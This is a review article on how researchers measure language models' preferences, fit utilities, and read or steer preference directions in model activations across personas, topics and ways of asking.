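# Shared internal representations of preference across contexts in language models

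## How a language model's preferences are measured and how directions are read from its activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When researchers ask such a model to choose between two options, it reliably picks some options over others. Researchers call these tendencies its preferences, without implying that it has feelings. They can also predict many of the choices from the numbers the network computes while producing its answer, often by measuring how far those numbers lie along a single direction.

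Some directions in a language model's activations transfer, meaning they predict or change its preferences in a new context without refitting. The new context can be a different task, topic, way of asking or character for the model to play. Directions that transfer are candidates for a shared representation of preference. Finding one requires measuring what the model prefers and relating those measurements to its activations.

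### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They compiled 500 one-line descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded the share of answers each option received. The 500 options make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm picked about 9,000, favouring options that looked close in value or had so far appeared in few comparisons.

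To turn these shares into a scale, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each option as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A choice between A and B then works as if the model drew one value from each curve and took the option with the higher draw, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Suppose A has mean 1.0, B has mean 0.2, and both have σ equal to 1. The gap is 0.8, the square root of 2 is about 1.41, and Φ(0.57) is about 0.71, so the model should pick A in roughly 71 of 100 trials. With both σ at 2 and the same means, the figure falls to about 61. Fitting consists of adjusting every μ and σ until the predicted shares come as close as possible to the observed ones.

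The fitted numbers have no natural zero and no natural unit. Add 5 to every mean and the gaps stay as they were; double every mean and every σ and the fraction inside Φ does not move. Choices therefore fix utilities only up to shift and scale, as Mazeika and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper, from February 2025. A utility of zero does not mark indifference, and a utility of 2 is not "twice as good" as a utility of 1. What does carry meaning is the comparison of gaps: A may exceed B by twice as much as B exceeds C. (A bare ranking, without choice probabilities, would not give even that, since any relabelling that kept the order would fit it equally well.)

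One can fit such a scale to any set of answers, including random ones, so it should be tested on choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted 92.0% of these held-out choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answers at random. Across 23 models, accuracy rose with general ability, with a correlation of about 0.76 between the fit and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer as ability rose and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They also found that probes on the activations of larger models could predict the utilities.

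This coherence result has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then offered each model outcomes from the top or the bottom of its own ranking as a reward for good work on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Blind judges favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges favoured the resulting work in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work when prompted to. A fitted utility therefore summarises a model's choices between options, but it may not predict what motivates the model.

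The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie, and averaging over both orders improved the fit for a wide range of models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count a cycle as incoherent even if it stems from a habit of picking the first option. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the task they chose. On questions taken largely from the website Quora, more capable models again had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). Excluding models with strong position habits weakened the correlation to −0.60, and on a set of occupational tasks the same exclusion left no reliable trend.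 More capable models may therefore appear more coherent partly because their choices depend more on the content of the options.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single scale can describe a model's preferences. If each option has one score and the same kind of noise disturbs every score, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the more lopsided of those two contests. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more than noise allows, even with the wording and order of options held fixed. The rule is somewhat stricter than the Thurstonian model requires, because that model gives each option its own σ. An option with a very wide curve wins close to half its contests against any other, so it can break the rule without changing the ranking. But no choice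 of σ can produce a loop, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and the study found loops too. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their alternative is a mixture: on each trial the model draws one of several complete orderings of the options and chooses according to it. This often predicted held-out choices better. On the car dilemmas, the number of orderings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Some models also needed several orderings to compare the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, which are factual questions, so multiple orderings do not necessarily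 reflect competing value systems. One utility per option is still a good summary for many purposes, but any direction fitted to those utilities also misses what they leave out.

### Finding and testing a direction

Inside the network, text passes through a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, typically thousands of them, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds its own contribution. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write this out in two steps, which together amount to

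x(k+1) = x(k) + attention output + MLP output.

Here x(k) is the activation that enters layer k. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on one token's numbers at a time. A direction d is a fixed list with as many numbers as x. The projection of x onto d is a single number, x·d̂, where d̂ is d scaled to length 1. It is calculated by multiplying x and d̂ entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy network with two numbers per token, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0).

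A linear probe finds a direction by regression. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, first fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, among them maths problems, coding requests, fiction and harmful requests. They then showed the model each task by itself, took the activation at the token that closes the user's message, and trained a probe of the form

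predicted utility = w·x + b.

With thousands of weights and only 4,000 training tasks, ordinary least squares would fit chance patterns in the training data. Ridge regression guards against this by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. Gilg and colleagues chose λ using 1,000 further tasks. The resulting w is the preference vector. Its direction doesn't depend on the arbitrary shift and scale of the utilities, because shifting them changes only b and rescaling them changes only the length of w.

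The other common recipe needs no utilities. One collects activations from text that shows some property and from text that lacks it, and subtracts the averages:

d = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it).

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference in means to separate a model's ordinary manner from its manner when playing other characters. The method is simple, but it doesn't account for how strongly each example shows the property. If the two sets of text also differ in length or topic, d will include that difference too.

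Both recipes find correlations. A probe may predict utilities from information that the network computes and never uses in choosing, much as one could predict a shopper's purchases from their postcode. Researchers therefore intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x ← x + αd.

In the toy network, α = 2 turns (3, 4) into (5, 4). If choices shift as α changes, the direction can influence them. Since activations differ in size between models and layers, researchers often state the strength of the push as a fraction of the typical length of x. Lu and colleagues found that a slight push away from a model's usual manner made it more likely to take on other characters, while a harder push often produced mystical or theatrical prose. An effect that appears only under a hard push may arise because the network has been driven far outside its normal range.

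Ablation takes the direction out:

x ← x − (x·d̂)d̂.

The toy activation becomes (0, 4), which leaves no component along d̂ for later computation to use. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies ablation to an 80-layer model. The researchers took the direction from layer 40 but removed it at every layer, because later layers can otherwise write it back. As a control, they also removed a random direction. This altered the text in 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the fitted direction suppressed the behaviour in all but a few cases. Without the control, a reader could not tell whether any disruption of this size would have suppressed the behaviour too.

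### Whose preferences, and how many

A model trained only to predict text can continue a pirate's speech as easily as a lawyer's. These characters are called personas. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model with curated conversations and human feedback, makes a helpful and harmless persona called the Assistant the default. A prompt or further training can replace it with another persona. *Utility Engineering* mostly tested models in their default state, so its utilities mainly describe the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues point out that the preferences a model shows may belong to the persona rather than to the model. For instance, the same network makes quite different choices when a prompt sets up an evil persona.

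Whether one expects preferences to stay the same across such changes depends on one's view of what values are. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, holds that an agent's values are many separate influences on its decisions. On this view, reinforcement forms each of these "shards" in particular circumstances, and the shard becomes active again in similar ones. A person may be patient with children and ruthless at cards without ever ranking patience against winning, and a model might likewise have one influence that bears on harmful requests and another that bears on untidy code. The rival view is that an agent has a single ranking and trades goods off at the same rates in every situation, so its choices vary only with its options and beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues lean toward this second view when they describe their findings as evidence of "an emerging global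 value system".

The coherence results only weakly distinguish between these pictures. A utility function that predicts 92% of one persona's choices in one format shows that those choices are consistent in that context. Shard theory allows this too, since a constant context could activate the same mix of influences every time. The mixtures of Chawla and colleagues are not direct evidence for shards either, because their model switches between orderings at random, whereas shards respond to circumstances. Testing between the pictures requires comparing choices across contexts, and even then behaviour gives only part of the answer. If the Assistant and an evil persona rank tasks differently, the network may contain two unrelated mechanisms of choice, or it may represent the preferred option in the same way for both personas even though they prefer different tasks.

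Researchers use probing to test whether a model represents its preferences along the same direction in every context. Probing can answer this in principle, because a direction fitted in one context can be tested in another. If the direction is shared, researchers also use probing to study whether it represents one set of values or only a general notion of "preferred", with the context determining what is preferred.

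## Five things a shared preference direction could be

Suppose researchers fit a direction to the Assistant's choices between tasks, and the same direction also predicts a pirate persona's choices. At least five accounts of the direction are compatible with this result. The list below orders them by the strength of their claims about how the model decides, from weakest to strongest. The order is rough because a model can satisfy some of the stronger accounts without satisfying every weaker one.

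### The five readings

The most modest reading is that the direction encodes descriptive content that correlates with preference. The Assistant tends to avoid harmful requests, so a direction that marks requests as harmful will predict many of its choices. It will also predict the pirate's choices if the pirate avoids some of the same requests. Gilg and colleagues distinguish between a model representing an ice cream as cold, which describes it, and representing it as good, which evaluates it. Even a spam filter would satisfy the descriptive reading, since it sorts text by content without representing anyone as liking anything.

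Less obvious properties also count as descriptive. One is how much the Assistant would like a task, if that number stays the same while the model plays a character who would hate the task. Another is salience, or how strongly an option stands out. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that brain studies confined to rewards cannot separate salience from value, because better rewards are also more salient. Very bad options do separate them, because they are salient but unwanted. The descriptive reading fails if the wording of a task stays fixed and the projection rises as the model comes to prefer the task more. In practice, a prompt has to cause that change in preference, so the full text is never quite the same, as Gilg and colleagues concede about their own tests.

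A direction could instead carry a shared value concept, a representation of being good or preferred that the model can apply to anybody. If Ana loves opera and Ben hates it, an opera ticket would have a high projection onto the direction when the text is about Ana's wishes and a low one when it is about Ben's. The direction need not reflect any preference of the model's own. This requires only the ability to predict what people like, so a program that predicts film ratings would meet the requirement even if it never acted on its predictions. This reading would be wrong if the model correctly answered that Ben would hate the ticket but the projection stayed as high as it was for Ana.

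A shared evaluative readout is a direction that carries the active persona's evaluation of an option, whichever persona is active, and this evaluation also helps cause the choice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar condition, Harding's "use criterion", which requires the system to use the information in its activations to perform a particular task. The paper considers this task-specificity a drawback because it makes claims about representation less general. It is helpful here because a model may use a direction to predict what Ben likes but not to make its own choices.

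The direction could be an evaluative readout even if the model only had a separate ranking of options for each persona. For example, one rule could rank treasure above paperwork for a pirate, and another could reverse that order for a clerk. In both cases, the model would represent each option's rank along the same direction and choose the higher one, without representing how much better it is. There would be no shared readout if pushing an option up the direction, at the layers where the model settles its choice, made only the Assistant more likely to pick it. Gilg and colleagues also consider whether the direction instead marks compliance with the persona prompt. If it does, a push should always move an evil persona towards the harmful task, whereas a push on a readout should favour whichever task receives it.

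The fourth reading, that the direction is a value currency, requires it to encode how much the model values each option. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines a common currency in human psychology as a single continuous dimension on which a chooser can place unlike options. A ranking records that a holiday beats $1,000, while a currency also records by how much. The weakest system of this kind gives each option one number and selects the option with the larger number, and it may convert goods into numbers at different rates for different personas. Suppose a model values a holiday at about $3,000, and a cash offer is raised from $1,000 to $5,000 in small steps. If the direction is a currency, the projection of the cash offer onto it rises throughout. If the projection stays flat except for a jump where the cash overtakes the holiday, the direction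 records ranks and the currency reading is false.

Goods can also be comparable without a single direction that encodes the value of all of them. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the brain puts rewards on a common scale but keeps them distinct, because the right action depends on which reward is on offer. In one brain-imaging study, taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity scaled to the same range. A language model might likewise have one direction for money and another for safety, and compare the two at a later layer.

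Nor can a linear probe establish a currency by itself. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, asks whether preference is like a price tag, which belongs to one item, or like rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own. Kirin's linear probe picked the reply that people preferred in about 61% of held-out pairs, without anyone asking the model for its view. One might hope to capture a comparison by training the probe on the difference between two replies' activations. But

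w·(xA − xB) = w·xA − w·xB,

so the result is still one price tag minus another. The probe finds the best price tags it can, whether or not the model uses any.

The most ambitious reading is that the direction belongs to a unified value system, with a single ranking of outcomes and constant exchange rates between them. The rival view to shard theory predicts such a system. In its weakest form, the system has one set of exchange rates, possibly covering very few things, and only the model's way of speaking changes between roles. The reading would be refuted if the model would give up as much as $100 as the Assistant to spare a stranger an hour of pain, but only $10 as a lawyer, while both personas agreed on all the facts. If the lawyer thought the stranger was faking, the difference would not be evidence either way, because that belief could explain it.

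Sripada's distinction between two kinds of currency helps separate these last two readings. An axiomatic currency is the utility function of economic theory, which summarises preferences that obey consistency rules without describing what produces them. A mechanistic currency is a quantity inside the chooser that causes its choices, which can be inconsistent. For example, two job candidates, one with a winning personality and one who works hard, might each be chosen half the time. If a third candidate who closely resembles the first is added, the newcomer takes support mostly from that candidate, so the two similar candidates might get 25% each while the hard worker keeps 50%. Sripada explains this by attention moving between attributes. When attention is on personality, the two similar candidates split the wins. This pattern breaks the axioms, but some mechanistic models predict it. The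 value currency defined above is mechanistic, so it can exist even when choices depend on context in ways that would count against unified values.

The table sets out what each reading predicts in four kinds of experiment.

| Reading | Inverting the persona's tastes | Judging a third person's preferences | Steering along the direction | Trading unlike goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive content | Projections stay as they were | Projections are the same whoever the person is | A push that attracts the Assistant may repel a persona with opposite tastes | Projections have no stable link to rates of exchange |
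| Shared value concept | Projections invert when the text concerns the persona's likes | Projections follow the third person's tastes | Predictions of what people like change; the model's own choices may not | Projections may rank the goods without setting a rate |
| Shared evaluative readout | Projections invert along with the choices | Projections stay with the persona that is choosing, unless the direction is also a value concept | Every persona picks the pushed option more often | Projections rank the goods; the size of the gaps may mean nothing |
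| Value currency | Projections invert, and the gaps match the strength of the new preferences | Same as for the evaluative readout | A push offsets a definite amount of another good | The choice switches where the projections cross; rates may differ between personas |
| Unified values | Tastes do not really invert; any change in choices comes from changed beliefs | The model's own ranking stays the same | A push offsets the same amount of another good in every context | Rates are the same in every context |

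Steering can change choices even if the direction is purely descriptive. If steering makes the model represent a task as less harmful, the Assistant will take the task more readily. An evil persona should then take it less readily, so steering is more informative under a persona with opposite preferences than under the Assistant alone.

### A critic, and models that choose nothing

A critic could predict every reader's taste perfectly, share none of it, and choose their own books by the colour of the cover. Such a critic would have a complete value concept but no evaluative readout. Altering the critic's estimate of how appealing a novel is would change their recommendations but not which books they chose for themselves. A steering experiment that changes only what a model predicts others will like therefore supports, at most, the claim that the direction is a value concept.

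Text-embedding models come close to being such critics. They turn a passage into a list of numbers that other programs use for searching or sorting, and do not make choices themselves. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether these numbers reflect how pleasant a situation is for a person. They used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Crowdworkers had ranked the scenarios in each pair by pleasantness from the perspective of a typical person in the United States. For example, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry pod.

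Freire and colleagues embedded the training scenarios and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, in order, without using labels. A logistic regression then predicted which of two scenarios was more pleasant from the difference between their projections onto these directions. When the researchers used just the first direction, the labels determined only which end of it meant "pleasant" and where to put the threshold.

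That single component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The best accuracy in the study was 81.84%, with 300 components. But Freire and colleagues note that the choice of dataset is itself a form of supervision. Its makers built it to isolate differences in pleasantness, so pleasantness had a good chance of dominating the variation. The dataset also uses only one imagined judge, the typical American, so it doesn't test whether the component reflects the preferences of people with unusual tastes, as a value concept in the full sense should.

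*Representation Engineering* (2023) used the same scenarios with LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a model that does write text, and compared several ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression found the direction that classified scenarios best, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behaviour. Directions from principal component analysis and from a difference in means did change it. To measure behaviour, the researchers cut scenarios off halfway, let the model continue them, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether pushing the model in the positive direction made the continuations happier. A direction that controlled only the tone of the model's writing could also pass this test.

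Embeddings may also blend different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) derived moral, grammatical and economic directions in a newer OpenAI embedding model by subtracting the embeddings of one set of adjectives from those of another. The moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, and their scores for a set of test sentences correlated at 0.80. Moral and economic value were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

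These findings make embeddings harder to use as a control. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate text-embedding model to see how well a task's content predicts utilities without the activations of the model making the choices. They acknowledge that this baseline carries some evaluative structure. A preference probe that only matched such a baseline could still be detecting a value concept that both models share.

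### An actor and two countries

Suppose an actor plays a miser on Monday and a saint on Tuesday, and uses the same sense of "appealing" for both roles. The actor finds coins appealing as the miser and giving them away appealing as the saint, and in each role chooses whatever is appealing. This sense is a shared evaluative readout. It is also a currency if the appeal comes in degrees that settle trade-offs, but the roles do not have unified values, since the rates of exchange change with the role. It need not be a value concept, because if asked during Monday's performance what the saint would like, the actor might work out the answer some other way.

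When a reader asks the critic to buy books for them, the critic becomes hard to tell from the actor, because an estimate of someone else's taste then drives a real purchase. Such an estimate might also drive a model's choices when a prompt tells it to choose as a certain character would. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) studied people in this position in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*. Participants in a brain scanner chose between a small sum soon and a larger sum later, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as a partner would have chosen. The researchers paired patient people with impatient ones so that their values would often conflict. When participants chose for themselves, activity in a lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex followed their own values, and activity in a higher part followed their partner's. When they chose for the partner,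 this pattern reversed. The lower region therefore followed the values behind the choice a person carried out, and the higher region followed the values behind the choice they only modeled, regardless of whose values they were.

The split may be less clear in general. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences* objects that the participants had already learned their partner's choices through practice and did not have to infer them. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues, 2019) reports value signals for both self and other in the higher region, across two tasks. Still, the experiment suggests a useful test for language models. The model would choose as one character while predicting what another likes, and we would check which character's preferences the direction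 tracks.

Finally, a preference direction could transfer perfectly between personas that represent value in the same way but assign different relative values to things. An analogy is two countries that both write prices as plain numbers. A loaf costs 2 and a haircut 20 in the first country, while a loaf costs 4 and a haircut 8 in the second. A visitor who has learned to read price tags in one country can find the more expensive of two items in the other. But the countries do not have unified prices, because a haircut is worth ten loaves in the first and two in the second.

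Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that even a single person lacks a common currency for comparing options across contexts. Suppose one candidate for an academic post has a citation index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and a rival has 40 and 7. The two can be ranked by research value or by teaching value. Walasek and Brown call these "covering values", each of which applies in its own context, and deny that any higher scale can weigh 22 points of citations against 3 of teaching. Preferences may then reverse because a different covering value has become relevant. Sripada replies that their objection, that a common currency would fix the trade-offs, applies only to an axiomatic common currency. If Walasek and Brown are right about language models too, the models cannot have unified values, but one direction could still represent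 whichever covering value is relevant at the time.

Fitted utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 7 for the pirate persona need not mean the same as a 7 for the Assistant. Ratios of utility gaps can be compared, however. Suppose that for one persona the gap from a loaf to a haircut is three times the gap from a loaf to a bar of soap. If the model's values are unified, the ratio must also be three for the other persona, provided that both have the same beliefs about these items.

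## Transfer across topics, tasks and ways of asking

If a preference direction only marks a few kinds of content that the model prefers, such as maths problems, it should fail to predict preferences about content left out of the probe's training data. Researchers can check this by training a probe on some topics and testing it on others. They can also change how they ask about the preference, for instance by asking for a rating instead of a choice. So far they have tested transfer across topics much more thoroughly than transfer across ways of asking.

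### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes on the same forced choices they had used to estimate utilities. They gave the model one outcome at a time, such as "You receive a kayak", and recorded its activations. A linear probe turned these into a mean and a variance for that outcome, and training adjusted the probe's weights until the resulting bell curves predicted the model's choices between pairs. An ordinary Thurstonian fit can give each outcome whatever mean suits the data, but the probe must compute every outcome's utility from the activations with the same weights. If the probe predicts choices almost as well as the ordinary fit, the activations must contain most of the information about utility.

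The probe's accuracy was close to chance in the smaller models, but it rose with size across Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and approached the accuracy of the ordinary fit in the largest. Later layers gave lower errors than earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues take the increase with size as evidence that utility representations emerge as models grow. Part of the increase may instead be because small models choose less coherently, which makes their choices harder for any probe to predict.

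Gilg and colleagues gave the model choices it had to act on, unlike hypothetical choices about items such as a kayak, which the model never receives. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources: real ChatGPT conversations, general instructions, competition maths, harmful requests, and requests that put a model's values in conflict. A language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics. On each trial, the model under study saw two tasks in random order, picked one and completed it.

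The researchers derived the preference vector from a ridge probe trained on activations for single tasks. For Gemma-3-27B, they recorded these activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. For Qwen-3.5-122B, they used the last token before the reply begins, which worked slightly better for that model. They held out 1,000 tasks for testing and took the utilities for these tasks from a separate round of choices, so noise shared between training and test data could not inflate the test results.

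On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The probe therefore accounts for about 75% and 89% of the variation in utility (the squared correlations). Noise in the utilities probably explains only a little of the rest. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project with 10,000 tasks, utilities from three repeat runs on Gemma correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. The method also worked on a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a correlation of 0.915.

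These correlations do not show that the probe detects an evaluation, because on Gemma a probe at layer 2 of 62 already reaches a correlation of about 0.6, when the network has barely begun to combine the words of the task. Fairly shallow features of the text therefore probably account for much of why the Assistant prefers some tasks to others. Accuracy peaks between layers 26 and 35. From about layer 26 onwards, probes from different layers point in similar directions, and each predicts well on activations from the others' layers.

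### Unseen topics and changed tastes

To test the probe on unfamiliar content, Gilg and colleagues trained it on 13 topics, applied it to the fourteenth, and repeated this for every topic. The correlation between predictions and utilities fell only to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen. They pooled the predictions for all topics before computing this correlation, so a probe scores well partly by getting the average utility of an unseen topic about right. For instance, it might predict low utilities for harmful requests because it was trained on legal and security questions, which Gemma also tends to avoid.

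A baseline probe that used embeddings from a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, shows how much such resemblances could help a probe. The preference probes beat this baseline on both models, and their lead grew when the test topic was new. The encoder was a strong baseline, since in one comparison it separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did. The earlier report used a much smaller encoder, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations.

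That report also tested a probe on activations from Gemma's base model, before post-training had made the Assistant its default persona. The probe predicted the finished model's utilities on unseen topics at 0.63. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. The base model may already represent what the character it is voicing would value, and post-training may then lead the model to use this representation for the Assistant. Or the base model may have complex descriptive features that correlate with the Assistant's tastes but aren't evaluative. Both explanations fit the finding that the finished model's advantage was largest on maths, coding and safety-related topics, which developers concentrate on in post-training.

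The direction might also depend on the particular mix of tasks. To test this, Gilg and colleagues removed one source of tasks at a time, refitted the utilities to the remaining choices and retrained the probe. They compared the new and old directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With more than 5,000 numbers per activation, two random directions would almost always have a similarity close to 0. The similarity ranged from 0.705 when they removed the general instructions to 0.959 when they removed the main source of harmful requests. The second result is mild evidence that the probe does not mainly detect harm, because the direction of such a probe should have changed a great deal without most of the harmful requests. But the change may have been small partly because that source was the smallest, with about a tenth of the training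 tasks, compared with a quarter for the general instructions.

Even a cosine of 0.7 can understate how similar two probes are. If activations hardly vary along some dimension, the probes can put quite different weights on it and still make the same predictions.

Holding out topics cannot rule out a descriptive feature that all the topics share, such as how constructive a task sounds. Ruling that out requires changing the model's preference for a task while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", then measured how much each prompt changed how often the model chose a task and the task's probe score. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The earlier report lists eight such subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, none of which was a topic in the probe's training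 data. Some of this correlation is easy to get, because a probe whose score simply rose for "adore" and fell for "hate" would also produce a high correlation.

A harder version of the test gave the model conflicting preferences about the subject and the type of task. For example, the model might read that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, then get a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't indicate which preference should take priority, but changes in the probe's output still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. The correlation was 0.86 when the prompt included only one preference.

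In the most delicate test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was to play. One version might end by saying that the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other that the character finds them painfully dull. The researchers then ranked 50 tasks by how much their probe scores differed between the two versions. The task that matched the changed sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. By chance, it would come first about one time in 50. Both failures on Qwen involved the same maths problem.

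A probe that scored only the content of the task could not produce these results, because the tasks never changed. The results count against the descriptive reading of the preference vector, at least in its simple form, but they don't distinguish a value concept from an evaluative readout. The prompts assign each taste to "you", so whoever loves cheese also makes the choice. A direction that represented what any person in the text would like should rise and fall in the same way.

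### Several directions predict, but one generalises

A network may store the same information in several places, so a successful probe does not rule out other directions that predict preferences equally well. To look for them, Gilg and colleagues used repeated projection on Gemma's activations at layer 32. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation so that the next probe had to find a different one, and repeated the process.

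Removing directions barely reduced accuracy on tasks from familiar topics, but on unseen topics accuracy collapsed after the first removal. This is probably because many features predict utility as long as the topics stay the same. Suppose a model likes maths and dislikes requests for weapons. A direction that responds to equations and another that responds to explosives will both help predict its choices among those tasks, but neither will help predict whether it prefers a recipe to a poem. Gilg and colleagues therefore describe the later directions as topic-specific confounds.

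Good accuracy on held-out tasks is therefore weak evidence for a general preference direction, since even the later probes achieved it. The collapse is better evidence that, for new topics, most of the usable linear signal lies along the first direction. However, this evidence comes from one layer of one model and covers only changes of topic. Under other personas, the second direction still predicted choices almost as well as the first. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is unique.

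### When different ways of asking agree

All of these probes were trained on choices between two options. Whether the same direction would work for ratings, rankings or advice depends on whether the model uses one internal scale for all of them, which behaviour alone cannot settle. Two formats may give the same ordering because they share a scale, or because separate mechanisms acquired similar preferences from the same training data. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because if a model gives almost everything 6 out of 7, its ratings will match its choices poorly even if both start from the same internal value.

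Small changes in wording seem to matter little, at least for some models. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini their forced choices in seven languages, with typos, with the question rephrased, and with labels such as Red and Blue instead of A and B. They also placed the question after long stretches of programming work. The utilities correlated highly across these versions. But every version was a forced choice, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), cited by Gilg and colleagues, caution that the elicitation format substantially affects what a study measures.

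In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models expressed similar preferences whether they compared options in pairs or ranked them in a list. They asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and computed Elo ratings from the results. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. The models could also rank the recipients alphabetically when asked, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to the preferred one, so the agreement did not come from a habit of listing names in a fixed order.

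Ratings agree less closely with choices. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, compared several measures of what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. Williams (2026) describes the procedure in detail in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers put transcripts of conversations into the model's context as though it had taken part in them. They then asked either which of two conversations had made it happier or less sad, or how happy a single conversation had made it on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47. At a correlation of that size, one measure explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

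Ren and colleagues found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models. They also optimised texts and images so that models would prefer them in forced choices, and these inputs raised self-reported happiness and made the models' replies more positive. They regard this as evidence that the measures reflect a shared underlying construct, but that construct could be little more than the recognition of cheerful text. One of the optimised texts lists comforts such as fresh bread, soft grass and a loved one's hand, and ends by describing the model as feeling safe, loved and at peace. A model that merely recognised cheerful text would prefer it, rate it highly and continue in the same tone. Larger models are presumably better at recognising cheerful text, so this explanation also predicts closer agreement with size. Williams similarly objects that the results do not distinguish a state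 that functions like pleasure from a preference, or from a judgement about what would be pleasant.

The gap between what a model says and what it does may matter more than the gap between its choices and its ratings. Economists call a preference "stated" if someone reports it and "revealed" if an observer infers it from what the person does. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) examines the consistency between the two. The distinction is less clear for language models. Mazeika and colleagues class their questions about kayaks as stated preferences, while Gilg and colleagues call their task choices revealed. In both cases the model answers by naming one of two options, but in the second it must then do the task.

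Open answers are one way to connect the two. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and let it answer freely. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a high rate given the many options available, but the models still often named a different one.

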